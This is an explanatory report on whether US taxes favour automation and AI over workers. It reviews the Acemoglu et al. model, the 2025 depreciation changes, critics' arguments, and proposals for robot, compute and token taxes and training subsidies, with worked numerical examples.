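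The rent argument doesn't fit this pattern well. It predicts that firms will automate jobs that pay workers far more than they could earn elsewhere, but people in their first job usually earn little more than their next best offer. Training is a more likely source of inefficiency because, as Neely notes, organizations use entry-level jobs to teach their trade and develop future managers.

Suppose a junior analyst costs $70,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $55,000. The job also teaches skills that will be worth $30,000 in later years, but the firm expects to keep only $10,000 of that because the analyst may leave or demand a raise. The firm automates because it saves $15,000 and gives up only $10,000. If the analyst finds another job that pays $70,000 but teaches nothing, society loses skills worth $30,000 to save $15,000.

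The analyst could prevent this by accepting $64,000. The firm would then prefer to keep the job, and the analyst would give up $6,000 now for skills worth $20,000 later. In the ADP data, however, changes in young workers' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, even as hiring fell. This could be because something, such as company pay scales or the cost of living, stops young people from accepting lower wages in exchange for training. It could also be because the training is no longer worth much.

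Most of the young workers who did not get jobs exposed to AI seem to have found others, since total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. How much is lost depends on what those other jobs teach and on how long experienced people keep their advantage over AI. If AI can do a senior analyst's work by the time today's graduates would have been ready for it, firms that hire fewer juniors save the cost of training people for jobs that will not exist.

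## Does the US tax system favor machines over workers?

When a firm uses AI in place of a junior analyst, part of what it saves is tax. Of every $100 that an American employer spends on a typical worker, about $75 reaches the worker, and taxes take most of the rest. Taxes take a much smaller share of the return on equipment and software. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that this difference leads firms to automate too much. Other economists dispute the tax rates, who ultimately pays the taxes, and how strongly people and firms respond to them.

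### The tax on a machine and the tax on a worker

The effective tax rate on a machine is the share of its return that goes to tax. If a machine has to earn 5 percent a year after depreciation to give investors the 4.5 percent they want after tax, the effective rate is 10 percent. The rate depends on the corporate tax rate, how soon the firm can deduct the machine's price, whether it borrowed to buy the machine, and the tax its shareholders and lenders pay on their income.

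How much the corporate tax lowers the return on a machine depends on how quickly the company can deduct the machine's price. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 machine and pays corporate tax at 21 percent. If it can deduct the whole price in the first year, it saves $21,000 in tax, so the machine costs it $79,000. The government later takes 21 percent of what the machine earns. The company has paid 79 percent of the price and keeps 79 percent of the earnings, so its rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. If it has to spread the deduction over many years, the deduction is worth less and the tax lowers the return.

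Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Faster deductions account for about half of the fall. They averaged the rates for different assets, types of company and sources of finance, weighted by how much firms invest in each way. They used the tax that corporations actually paid, which was about 17.5 percent of profits in 2018.

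Their tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent, which is roughly the total for a worker whose employer spends $91 on salary and $9 on benefits.

| Part of the labor tax | Amount per $100 of labor cost |
|---|---|
| Payroll taxes, 15.3 percent of salary | $14 |
| Income tax, a little over 9 percent of salary | $8.50 |
| Benefits that workers value at less than their cost | $3 |
| Total | $25.50 |

The paper includes the last item, though it isn't a tax in the usual sense, because studies suggest that workers value a dollar spent on health insurance and other benefits at about 65 cents. It counts the other 35 cents as lost. The rate rises to 33.5 percent if it also includes the disability, unemployment and other payments that people give up when they work.

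### The rates the model recommends

A common principle in tax theory is to tax most lightly whatever responds most to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues apply it in two formulas, where t_K is the best rate on capital and t_L the best rate on labor:

t_K / (1 − t_K) = m / e_K

t_L / (1 − t_L) = m / e_L − (1 − m) × g

Here e_K is the percentage by which the supply of capital grows when investors keep 1 percent more of its return, and e_L is the percentage by which hours of work grow when workers keep 1 percent more of their pay. The term m reflects how much the government needs revenue. The last term, g, is the gap between the wage and the lowest pay a worker would accept, so it resembles an average worker rent. Because of this gap, some people who want to work at the going wage can't find a job, and a lower labor tax partly corrects for that.

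The paper sets e_K at 0.65, e_L at 0.7 and g at 0.15. Estimates of how much people's earnings permanently fall when they lose a job range from 5 to 25 percent, and g is the midpoint. With m at about 0.236, the formulas give tax rates of 26.65 percent for capital and 18.22 percent for labor. If g were zero and m stayed the same, the labor rate would be about 25 percent. The recommendation to tax labor much less than capital therefore comes mostly from the assumption that the economy already has too few jobs.

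In the model, moving from the rates of the 2010s to these rates raises employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. The gain in welfare is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, because people who take the extra jobs give up time they valued. If lower labor taxes also encourage people to get more education, the best labor tax rate falls to 16.9 percent and employment rises by 5.73 percent.

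### Why the model taxes some automation

Acemoglu and colleagues would not tax automation if other taxes were set at the rates they recommend. The prices of workers and machines would then reflect their value to society, so a firm would be right to choose the cheaper one.

At actual US tax rates, some automation that is profitable for a firm costs society more than it saves. Suppose a worker costs $33.56 an hour and takes home $25, while a machine does the same work for $33.50. The firm saves 6 cents an hour by automating. If the worker then can't find another job, they lose $25 an hour and gain free time worth less than that to them, and the government loses most of the $8.56 difference between the worker's cost and take-home pay. Preventing this automation would sacrifice almost no efficiency, because the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

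The paper's automation tax applies only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. If other taxes stay as they were in the 2010s, the best rate is 10.15 percent, so a firm would automate one of these tasks only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. In the example, the firm would buy the machine only if it cost less than about $30 an hour, so it would still buy one that cost $10.

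| Policy | Capital tax | Labor tax | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | None | | |
| Recommended rates | 26.65% | 18.22% | None | +4.02% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax only | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.18% |

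A cut in the tax on capital can be combined with a tax on automation, as in the fourth row, because cheaper machines displace nobody in tasks that machines already do. When the price of the invoice software fell from 10 cents to 5, for example, no workers were displaced. Cheaper machines also raise demand for the human work that goes with those tasks. A tax on all robots would discourage investment in these machines as well as investment that automates more tasks.

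Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that correcting the tax rates may not be enough. If past taxes have left automation technology far ahead of technology that creates new tasks, developers will find it cheaper to keep improving automation. A government might need to subsidize the alternative for a time, as it might with clean energy when dirty energy has a head start. They don't estimate the size of this effect.

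### What each extra job costs the government

Lawmakers often defend tax cuts on investment as a way to create jobs. The next table shows the paper's estimates of what several reforms would have achieved, starting from the tax rates of 2000. Each would have cost about 10.5 percent of the revenue from these taxes, except the second, which would have cost 16 percent.

| Reform | Capital tax | Labor tax | Employment | Cost per extra job |
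|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capital tax cuts up to the mid-2010s | 10% | 25.5% | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| The same plus the 2017 cuts | 5% | 25.5% | +1.47% | $169,857 |
| Labor tax cut | 20% | 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Capital tax cut with an 11.42% automation tax | 8.58% | 25.5% | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Recommended rates | 26.65% | 18.22% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

Cutting the tax on capital creates some jobs because firms expand, but it also leads them to automate more tasks. Cutting the tax on labor makes expansion cheaper without that side effect. An automation tax alone has no cost per job because it raises revenue. These results come from a model, not from records of what happened after each reform, so they depend on its assumptions about how people respond.

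### How much taxes change what a firm pays

A gap of 20 percentage points between two tax rates sounds decisive, but it has a smaller effect on a firm's choice. The yearly cost of using a machine, per dollar of its price, is

d + r / (1 − t)

where d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year, r is the return that investors need after tax, and t is the effective tax rate. The tax applies only to the return, and most of the cost of a short-lived machine is its loss of value. The table assumes that r is 5 percent and compares the present low tax rate on machines with the rate the model recommends.

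| $100,000 asset | Value lost each year | Yearly cost at a 5% tax | Yearly cost at a 26.65% tax | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30% | $35,263 | $36,817 | 4.4% |
| Factory equipment | 15% | $20,263 | $21,817 | 7.7% |
| Building | 3% | $8,263 | $9,817 | 18.8% |

The labor tax matters more than the capital tax because it applies to the whole wage. To leave a worker with $25 an hour, an employer spends $33.56 if the labor tax is 25.5 percent and $30.57 if it is 18.22 percent, a saving of 8.9 percent. If both taxes moved to the recommended rates, about two-thirds of the change in relative costs would come from cheaper labor and a third from more expensive software.

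Together, the two changes would reverse a firm's decision only when the choice was close. Software that does an hour's work for $30.20 is now 10 percent cheaper than the $33.56 worker. After the changes, the software would cost about $31.50 and the worker $30.57. Software that does the same work for $3 would still be far cheaper than the worker. As AI gets cheaper, taxes of this size will therefore change fewer decisions.

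Many firms pay a monthly fee for access to an AI system instead of buying one. They deduct the fee as an ordinary expense, just as they deduct wages, so faster deductions for equipment don't help them directly. The AI supplier benefits because it owns or rents the servers, and it may pass on some of the saving. If servers make up half of its costs and become 4 percent cheaper to use, its fees might fall by 2 percent.

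Payroll tax is the clearest remaining tax difference between an AI contract and a salary. An employer pays 7.65 percent on top of most salaries, so a $60,000 salary costs $64,590 before benefits, while a $60,000 AI contract costs $60,000.

### The 2025 tax law and newer estimates

Bonus depreciation, the rule that lets firms deduct much of the price of equipment and software in the first year, began at 30 percent in 2002. The 2017 tax law raised it to 100 percent, but only until 2022. It then fell by 20 points a year and was 40 percent at the start of 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the 100 percent rate for property that firms acquire after January 19, 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *OBBBA offers new ways to accelerate depreciation*. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects this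 to cost about $363 billion over ten years.

The law also changed how firms deduct research spending, including the cost of software they develop for themselves. From 2022, firms had to spread these deductions over five years. A developer that earned $10 million and spent it all on engineers could deduct at most $2 million in the first year, so it could owe $1.68 million or more in corporate tax despite making no profit. Firms can now deduct domestic research immediately but must still spread foreign research over 15 years, according to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025). The change helps developers of AI that assists workers as much as developers of AI that automates their work.

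Junior hiring began to fall after late 2022. The tax treatment of software was becoming less generous until July 2025, so new tax breaks are unlikely to have started the decline.

MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (October 2026) presented the 2020 paper's 25.5 and 5 percent as today's rates. Newer estimates suggest the gap is, if anything, wider. The table shows the Congressional Research Service's effective tax rates on new corporate investments, from *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

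| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After the law | After, if shareholders provide the money | After, if the firm borrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. For labor, the OECD estimates that taxes took 30 percent of the cost of employing a single American with average pay and no children in 2025. Unlike the 2020 figure, this doesn't count any loss on benefits. The average across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was 35.1 percent.

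The 2025 law nevertheless had a small effect on costs, as the formula predicts. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it cut the yearly cost of corporate equipment by 2.5 percent and of software by 1.7 percent. It expects business investment to rise by about 1.3 percent as a result (range 0.7 to 2 percent). Brosy reports a similar estimate from the Tax Policy Center that the permanent deductions and a looser limit on interest deductions will raise investment by 1.5 percent by 2035.

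### Does an immediate deduction favor machines?

Critics of the 2020 paper say that letting firms deduct the cost of machines immediately merely treats machines like wages. Michel (2026) notes that firms already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Watson makes the same argument in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment.

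They are right about the corporate tax. A company that spends $100,000 on either wages or a machine now saves the same $21,000 in the same year, and slower deductions for machines would favor workers. But the argument leaves out borrowing and the taxes that workers and investors pay on what they receive. A company that borrows to buy a machine can deduct the full price and, within limits, the interest on the loan, which is why the rates in the last column are so low. In the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025), corporations finance about a third of their investment with debt. The taxes on workers and investors account for most of the gap in the 2020 paper.

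Michel and Watson dispute that gap too. Michel cites a US Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17 percent of labor income on average, and estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that average tax rates on investment are between the mid-20s and mid-30s. Watson cites work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that found labor taxes only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. These figures would change the paper's conclusion, because with a labor tax of 17 percent and the paper's other assumptions, the model's formulas imply that capital is undertaxed only if its rate is below about 26 percent.

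The two sides use different tax rates. Average rates include the tax on unusually profitable investments, while the paper uses the marginal rate, which applies to an investment that only just pays for itself. If a machine costs $100,000 and brings in earnings worth $150,000 today, the company owes tax on the $50,000 gain even after deducting the full price, but it would buy the machine anyway. Because so-so automation earns little or no such gain, the marginal rate is the better guide to whether taxes encourage it. Average rates matter more for other decisions, such as which country to build a data center in.

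Michel also says the 5 percent figure is low because it ignores timing, since taking a deduction early means paying more tax later. Eric Zwick, an economist who studies business taxes, raised a similar concern in a comment published with the 2020 paper. The concern is reasonable, because Acemoglu and colleagues based their corporate tax rate on one year's receipts at a time. But the Congressional Research Service, which converts future taxes and deductions to their present value, finds even lower rates.

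### Who bears the payroll tax

A payroll tax can encourage automation only if it makes workers more expensive to employ. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) argues that it doesn't, because employers recover the tax by paying lower wages. The paper also argues that workers pay their own income tax. Michel agrees that workers bear nearly all of the payroll tax but accepts that it affects their decisions about work.

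The table shows what this means for the proposed cut in labor tax from 25.5 to 18.22 percent.

| Who gains from the tax cut | Employer's cost per hour | Worker's take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $33.56 | $25.00 |
| Employers get all of it | $30.57 | $25.00 |
| Workers get all of it | $33.56 | $27.44 |
| Split implied by the 2020 model | About $32.30 | About $26.40 |

If workers get the whole tax cut, a firm has no new reason to prefer them to machines. The last row starts from the paper's 4.02 percent rise in employment. Under the paper's assumption about how readily people work more, take-home pay has to rise by about 6 percent to produce that increase, which leaves employers a saving of just under 4 percent. The 8.9 percent saving calculated earlier is therefore the most that employers could gain, and the paper's model predicts less than half of that.

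How employers and workers split the tax depends on how many more people would work if take-home pay were higher. If hardly anyone would, employers can pass the tax on to workers without losing staff, and the tax has little effect on automation. Lawrence Katz, a labor economist who also commented on the paper, thought people might respond less to pay than assumed in the paper. But an employer can't cut a minimum-wage worker's pay to cover its share of the tax.

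Workers also get back some of what the paper counts as tax. Payroll taxes help fund Social Security pensions, which are larger for people who earned more. If workers saw a third of the payroll tax as saving for their own retirement, the effective labor rate would fall from 25.5 to about 21 percent. Leaving out the item for undervalued benefits would lower it by another 3 percentage points. Together, these changes would narrow the gap with machines but not close it at the marginal rates.

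### How much the supply of capital responds

Much of the academic debate is about e_K, the responsiveness of the supply of capital. If a small tax on capital greatly reduces investment, the best tax rate is low, and today's low rates are closer to right. The paper's figure of 0.65 comes mainly from studies of wealth taxes in small European countries. Zwick called this figure nonstandard and pointed to an American study of an early round of bonus depreciation that estimated e_K at between 6 and 14. At the conference, the economist Robert Hall said that Robert Barro had made a convincing case in the early 1970s that e_K is infinite, and suggested that the best tax on capital would then be about 10 percent.

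By the paper's formulas, with labor taxed at 25.5 percent and capital at 10 percent, the tax system stops being biased against labor when e_K passes about 2.8. If capital is taxed at 5 percent, the threshold is about 5.9. Katz's concern is that money can easily move abroad, which might push e_K above 1. That would not be enough to reverse the paper's conclusion, but the estimates that Zwick cites are high enough to do so.

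Acemoglu replied that capital can be very responsive for an individual firm even if total household saving is not. This is a good reason to discount the figures of 6 to 14, which come from a temporary tax break on particular goods. The argument is less convincing for a single country, because foreigners can also finance American machines. Acemoglu agreed that the figure is very uncertain, so the paper better supports the claim that US taxes are biased against labor than a precise rate of 26.65 percent.

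Zwick also questions how the model treats g, the flaw in the job market. The model has no similar flaw in financial markets, although many firms struggle to borrow for good projects. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a flaw of the same size for capital, the gains from reform fell by about half. Katz said that American workers have lost bargaining power over recent decades. If so, g has shrunk, which may have offset the effect of falling taxes on machines.

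ITIF goes further and argues that governments should favor machinery, because a company that buys new equipment also benefits other companies. The economist James Poterba made a similar point at the conference but did not estimate the size of the benefit. The 2020 model leaves out any such benefit. If it is large, the best tax on equipment could be well below 26.65 percent, though the benefit probably differs a good deal between a new kind of machine and another self-checkout till.

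### What happened when taxes on machines fell

Past tax cuts offer a more direct test of whether cheaper machines replace workers. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties that gained more from bonus depreciation with counties that gained less. The counties that gained more had 3.3 percent higher investment and 2 percent higher employment, while wages did not change. Zwick and James Mahon found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break also spent more on pay.

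These results count against the idea that tax breaks for machines reduce employment overall. They don't contradict the 2020 model, which also predicts that such tax cuts create some jobs, though at a high cost. Comparisons between counties can exaggerate the national gain, because some of the new jobs may have moved from elsewhere. Tuzel and Zhang found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

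The longer history doesn't fit neatly with the idea that taxes are a main cause of automation. In Zwick's reading, the investment tax credit of 1981 to 1986, combined with other rules of the time, was more generous to equipment than the recent tax breaks. Watson cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that greater use of robots raised productivity and wages without changing total hours worked, although low-skilled workers may have lost out. That study supports automation in general but provides little evidence about the marginal automation that the paper argues against.

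The economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the 2020 paper offered no direct evidence that firms automate more where taxes favor machines. Researchers could in principle test this across countries, because taxes on labor differ widely, from 24.8 percent of labor costs in South Korea to 49.3 percent in Germany by the OECD's measure. Without such a test, there is stronger evidence that US taxes favor machines than that they have caused much automation.

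### Could a government collect an automation tax?

The paper's automation tax depends on knowing which tasks people still do better than machines. Katz doubted that tax officials could tell, because the same type of software can help workers in one office and displace them in another. ITIF imagines a tax inspector saying that a machine replaced a worker and the company denying it.

An automation tax would also give companies a reason to relabel their purchases, and Zwick expected it to create a lot of work for accountants. Bonus depreciation already supports a consulting trade called cost segregation, in which specialists reclassify parts of a new building as short-lived equipment so that the owner can deduct their cost immediately.

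A tax official might also misjudge a technology that looks so-so at first. Katz's example is the self-driving truck, which might replace many long-distance drivers for a small saving. But it might also lead to new roads and cheaper transport, and so to more local deliveries of goods that can't now travel far. The tax might fail to protect jobs in industries that face foreign competition. Katz cites French research in which automation increased employment in those industries but not in others. If the tax keeps an American factory from automating while a French one does, the American workers may lose their jobs anyway.

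Acemoglu conceded at the conference that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought, and said governments could instead reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes. For AI, the payroll tax cut would probably do more, since firms already deduct AI fees and wages the same way. But the government would lose revenue even on workers whose jobs AI didn't threaten. Katz preferred wage subsidies for the workers most at risk, which would cost less than a general cut but would require officials to identify those workers, rather than the machines to tax.

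## What taxes, subsidies and public purchasing could change

A government can change the general tax rates on labor and capital. It can also tax robots or AI services, pay firms to train their staff, buy tools that help nurses and teachers, and give workers more say over how employers use AI. These measures address different problems, and some would also discourage firms from building the AI assistants that their supporters want.

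### Taxing robots for one generation

Economists usually oppose taxes on machines because of a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees published in 1971. It holds that a government should tax what people earn and buy, not the things that firms use to make other goods. A tax on ovens, for example, leads bakers to make bread more wastefully, which a tax on bread avoids. The theorem assumes that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same income, which income taxes don't normally do.

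*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what kind of worker they are or how many hours they work.

Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour, an engineer earns $80, and the government pays a supplement to anyone who earns $800 a week. The clerk has to work 40 hours to qualify, but the engineer has to work only 10. If the supplement is generous, some engineers will cut their hours to get it, which limits how much the government can offer. A robot tax raises clerks' pay relative to engineers'. If it changes their wages to $22 and $76, the clerk needs about 36 hours to qualify and the engineer about 10.5. Engineers then have slightly less reason to cut their hours, so the government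 can give clerks more.

In the full model, people permanently choose an occupation before they start work, and robots get cheaper every decade. The best tax on robots is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. It falls to zero once the workers who chose their occupations before the policy began have retired. Helping older clerks does not affect anyone's choice of career, but promising to help future clerks would draw young people into work that robots are taking over.

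Even at 7 percent, the tax would change a firm's decision only when the robot and the worker cost nearly the same, since the firm would still buy any robot that was more than about 6.5 percent cheaper than the worker. The narrower 10.15 percent automation tax in the 2020 paper works in a similar way.

The plan also requires governments to promise not to tax robots again, and they would find that promise hard to keep. Each later decade would have another group of older clerks who could not change jobs, and governments would want to help them with a new robot tax. Young people who expected this would have less reason to train for other work.

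AI weakens the case for ending the tax on schedule. The model assumes that young people can escape automation by choosing non-routine work, but many of the young Americans whom firms have stopped hiring had chosen such work. If AI starts to automate each occupation soon after people train for it, every generation will include workers who chose the wrong one.

AI may also replace people who earn more than average, so a tax that protected their jobs could widen the pay gap. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests this could happen soon.

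Other models give different answers. Slavík and Yazici, whose work Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, found that taxes on equipment should start high and rise over time. Their model leaves out technical progress and the choice of skills, the two features that bring the robot tax down to zero in the Guerreiro model. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) uses a model fitted to the US economy and finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. These disagreements are a good reason not to make a robot tax permanent.

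South Korea, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a country that has already acted on automation, reduced a tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points in 2017. News reports often call this the first robot tax, but it only reduced a subsidy. If the credit fell from 3 to 1 percent, a $100,000 machine would cost $99,000 after the credit instead of $97,000. South Korea still had more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That does not show what firms would have bought under the old credit, but a 2 percent price rise was unlikely to change their purchases much.

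### Which AI taxes affect hiring

Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments should raise money as AI takes over more work. They distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will put up money, from the rent, which is anything above that. If investors will build a data center for a return of 5 percent and it earns 12 percent, the other 7 percentage points are rent. A tax on the normal return makes some data centers not worth building, while a tax on the rent raises money without changing the decision to build. Tax officials struggle to tell rent from a reward for taking risks.

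They use this principle to sort the proposed taxes. Their advice below is for a period when AI does much of the work but people are still the main consumers.

| Tax | What it falls on | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Computing hardware | Only as a fallback, because it discourages investment |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Only as a fallback, for the same reason |
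| Token tax | Text, images and other AI output | Charge consumers and exempt businesses |
| Robot services tax | Robotic home cleaning or personal care, for example | Charge the customer |
| Digital services tax | AI subscriptions, for example | Collect it through existing sales taxes |

The token tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempts businesses, so it would have almost no direct effect on whether firms replace workers. A household would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but an insurer that replaced its claims handlers would not. A government that wants to discourage replacement has to tax business use, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against when the aim is to raise money. They accept one reason to do it anyway, which is Korinek and Stiglitz's argument that if redistribution is costly, a tax on robots, compute or tokens can push developers towards technology that raises workers'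 pay.

American proposals often combine the two aims. Bill Gates now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots to deter firms from replacing people, according to Pringle (2026). In June, the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, listed former presidential candidate Andrew Yang's proposal to tax computing power and President Trump's call for AI firms to "give something back". Simon Johnson, one of the economists behind the pro-worker paper, has called a compute tax a sensible option for slowing automation. In late October, the MIT Stone Center still described taxes on AI developers and on companies that replace workers with AI as proposals.

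### Why a token tax also falls on assistants

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of a model, which the seller would collect. The tax is simple because the seller already counts tokens to bill its customers. But the count doesn't show how customers use the text. An AI reply that a support agent edits before sending uses about as many tokens as one sent automatically.

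A high token tax could even discourage the use of assistants before it discouraged the use of replacements. For the $60,000 clerk, an assistant was worth $9,000 a year and a replacement $60,000. Suppose the assistant uses $6,000 of tokens a year and the replacement $18,000.

| Tax on tokens | Firm's yearly gain from the assistant | Firm's yearly gain from the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $42,000 |
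| 20% | $1,800 | $38,400 |
| 100% | −$3,000 | $24,000 |

The assistant stops being worthwhile at a tax of 50 percent, while the replacement stays worthwhile until the tax reaches 233 percent. With so-so automation, a much lower tax can change the firm's choice. If the replacement used $55,000 of tokens, a 10 percent tax would raise its cost to $60,500 and the firm would keep the clerk. A low token tax can therefore stop some of the automation that does society the least good, though such cases will become rarer as AI gets cheaper.

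One possible rate for a token tax is the employer's payroll tax rate of 7.65 percent. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, points out that American firms pay Social Security contributions for every worker but not for AI. Taxing tokens at the payroll tax rate would remove that difference, but it would probably overcorrect, because the payroll tax also earns the worker a pension.

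Rajan would start with a low rate and raise it gradually, to avoid holding back adoption. Rajan notes that officials can't track payments to foreign AI providers as easily as payments to domestic ones, but thinks this problem is solvable. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is harder to tax, since it buys no tokens. Large firms can run their own models more easily than small ones, so a high token tax would give them an advantage.

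World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy* advises against any tax on a specific technology, partly because governments find it hard to define what is being taxed. For example, if a tax on AI covers the whole of a spreadsheet program with an AI feature, it falls on ordinary software too. If it covers only the AI feature, the seller has a reason to give the feature away and charge more for the spreadsheet.

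### Replacing the revenue from wages

Another argument for taxing AI is that governments depend on taxing wages. In a RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger and colleagues (2026) estimate that taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue. They cite an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, with highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers affected most.

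The government's revenue loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. Suppose an AI system that costs $20,000 a year to run replaces an employee who costs $100,000 a year. The government used to collect a quarter of the $100,000 in tax and now collects 21 percent of any profit. A monopoly supplier can charge almost $100,000 for the system and make a taxable profit of almost $80,000. Competing suppliers charge $20,000, so customers get the savings as lower prices and there is little profit to tax.

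| Yearly tax revenue (it was $25,000 before) | Worker moves to an $80,000 job | Worker finds no job |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly AI supplier | $36,800 | $16,800 |
| Competing AI suppliers | $20,000 | $0 |

The example leaves out taxes paid by the supplier's staff and shareholders, and any spending on unemployment benefits. Competition leaves the government with less money, though customers gain $80,000. A tax on what people buy could collect part of that gain, but the federal government has no general sales tax.

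Gates has argued since 2017 that robots should be taxed because the workers they replace paid tax. Guerreiro and colleagues reject this reason because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Their model resembles the left-hand column of the table, since its routine workers keep working for lower pay. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider more possibilities, using US scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital.

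If labor's share of income keeps falling, no tax on labor can replace the lost revenue. Suppose a government could collect at most 60 percent of labor income, because higher rates would discourage work enough to reduce revenue. It could raise 36 percent of national income when labor earned 60 percent of that income, but only 6 percent when labor earned 10 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to taxes on consumption. A permanent 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, since $100 then buys only $80 of goods. The tax does not penalize saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Ordinary sales taxes take a larger share of poor households' income, so Korinek and Lockwood pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone.

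Consumption taxes would fail in a more extreme future in which AI systems owned most capital and used most output for purposes that benefit nobody. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less later. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. In one example where people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the tax rises to about 11 percent, because people who expect to be much richer later would rather have more now.

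A government could also prepare for AI replacing workers by buying shares in AI companies through a public fund. The fund would earn little if AI fell short of expectations and a lot if AI replaced much of the workforce, when tax revenue would fall. Unlike a tax, buying shares at the market price does not discourage investment, but it could lose public money in a crash and gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

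Very high taxes on AI companies could defeat their own purpose. Michel argues that rates near 100 percent would push development abroad and greatly reduce AI spending, and therefore the expected revenue. This is a strong objection to taxes based on where companies build AI, but a weaker one to taxes based on where customers use it, because an American buyer would owe the tax wherever the supplier was.

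### Paying firms to train and hire

Rajan would combine the token tax with a tax credit for training workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, even at another company. This addresses firms' tendency to provide too little training when other employers will share the benefit.

In the junior analyst example, the firm automated the job because doing so saved $15,000 and gave up only $10,000 in future benefits. A credit of $6,000, paid in three installments of $2,000, would be just enough to make the firm keep the job if it expected the analyst to stay employed. Because the credit doesn't depend on the analyst staying with the same firm, it also reduces the firm's worry about training someone who then leaves for a competitor.

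Firms might claim the credit for training they would have provided anyway, or for courses that teach very little. They would also prefer to train the workers least likely to lose their jobs, since the credit stops if the worker becomes unemployed. Rajan suggests that the government could let firms use the credit only to reduce their token tax. That would limit the credit to firms that use AI, so many small employers would get nothing. In May 2026, 20 percent of American firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 37 percent of firms with at least 250.

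There is better evidence on subsidies for employing people than on credits for retraining them. Sweden cut employers' payroll tax for workers aged 26 or younger from 31 to 15 percent between 2007 and 2009. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) compares these workers with slightly older ones who did not qualify. The young workers' employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them left or lost their jobs. Their take-home pay did not rise relative to the older group's, which counts against the view that workers always get the benefit of a payroll tax cut.

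A subsidy like this is expensive because it covers people who would have had jobs anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 young people would be working without it, at $30,000 a year, and the tax cut adds 2.5 jobs. A cut of 16 percentage points costs $4,800 for each of the 62.5 workers, or $120,000 for each extra job, before counting the other taxes the new employees pay.

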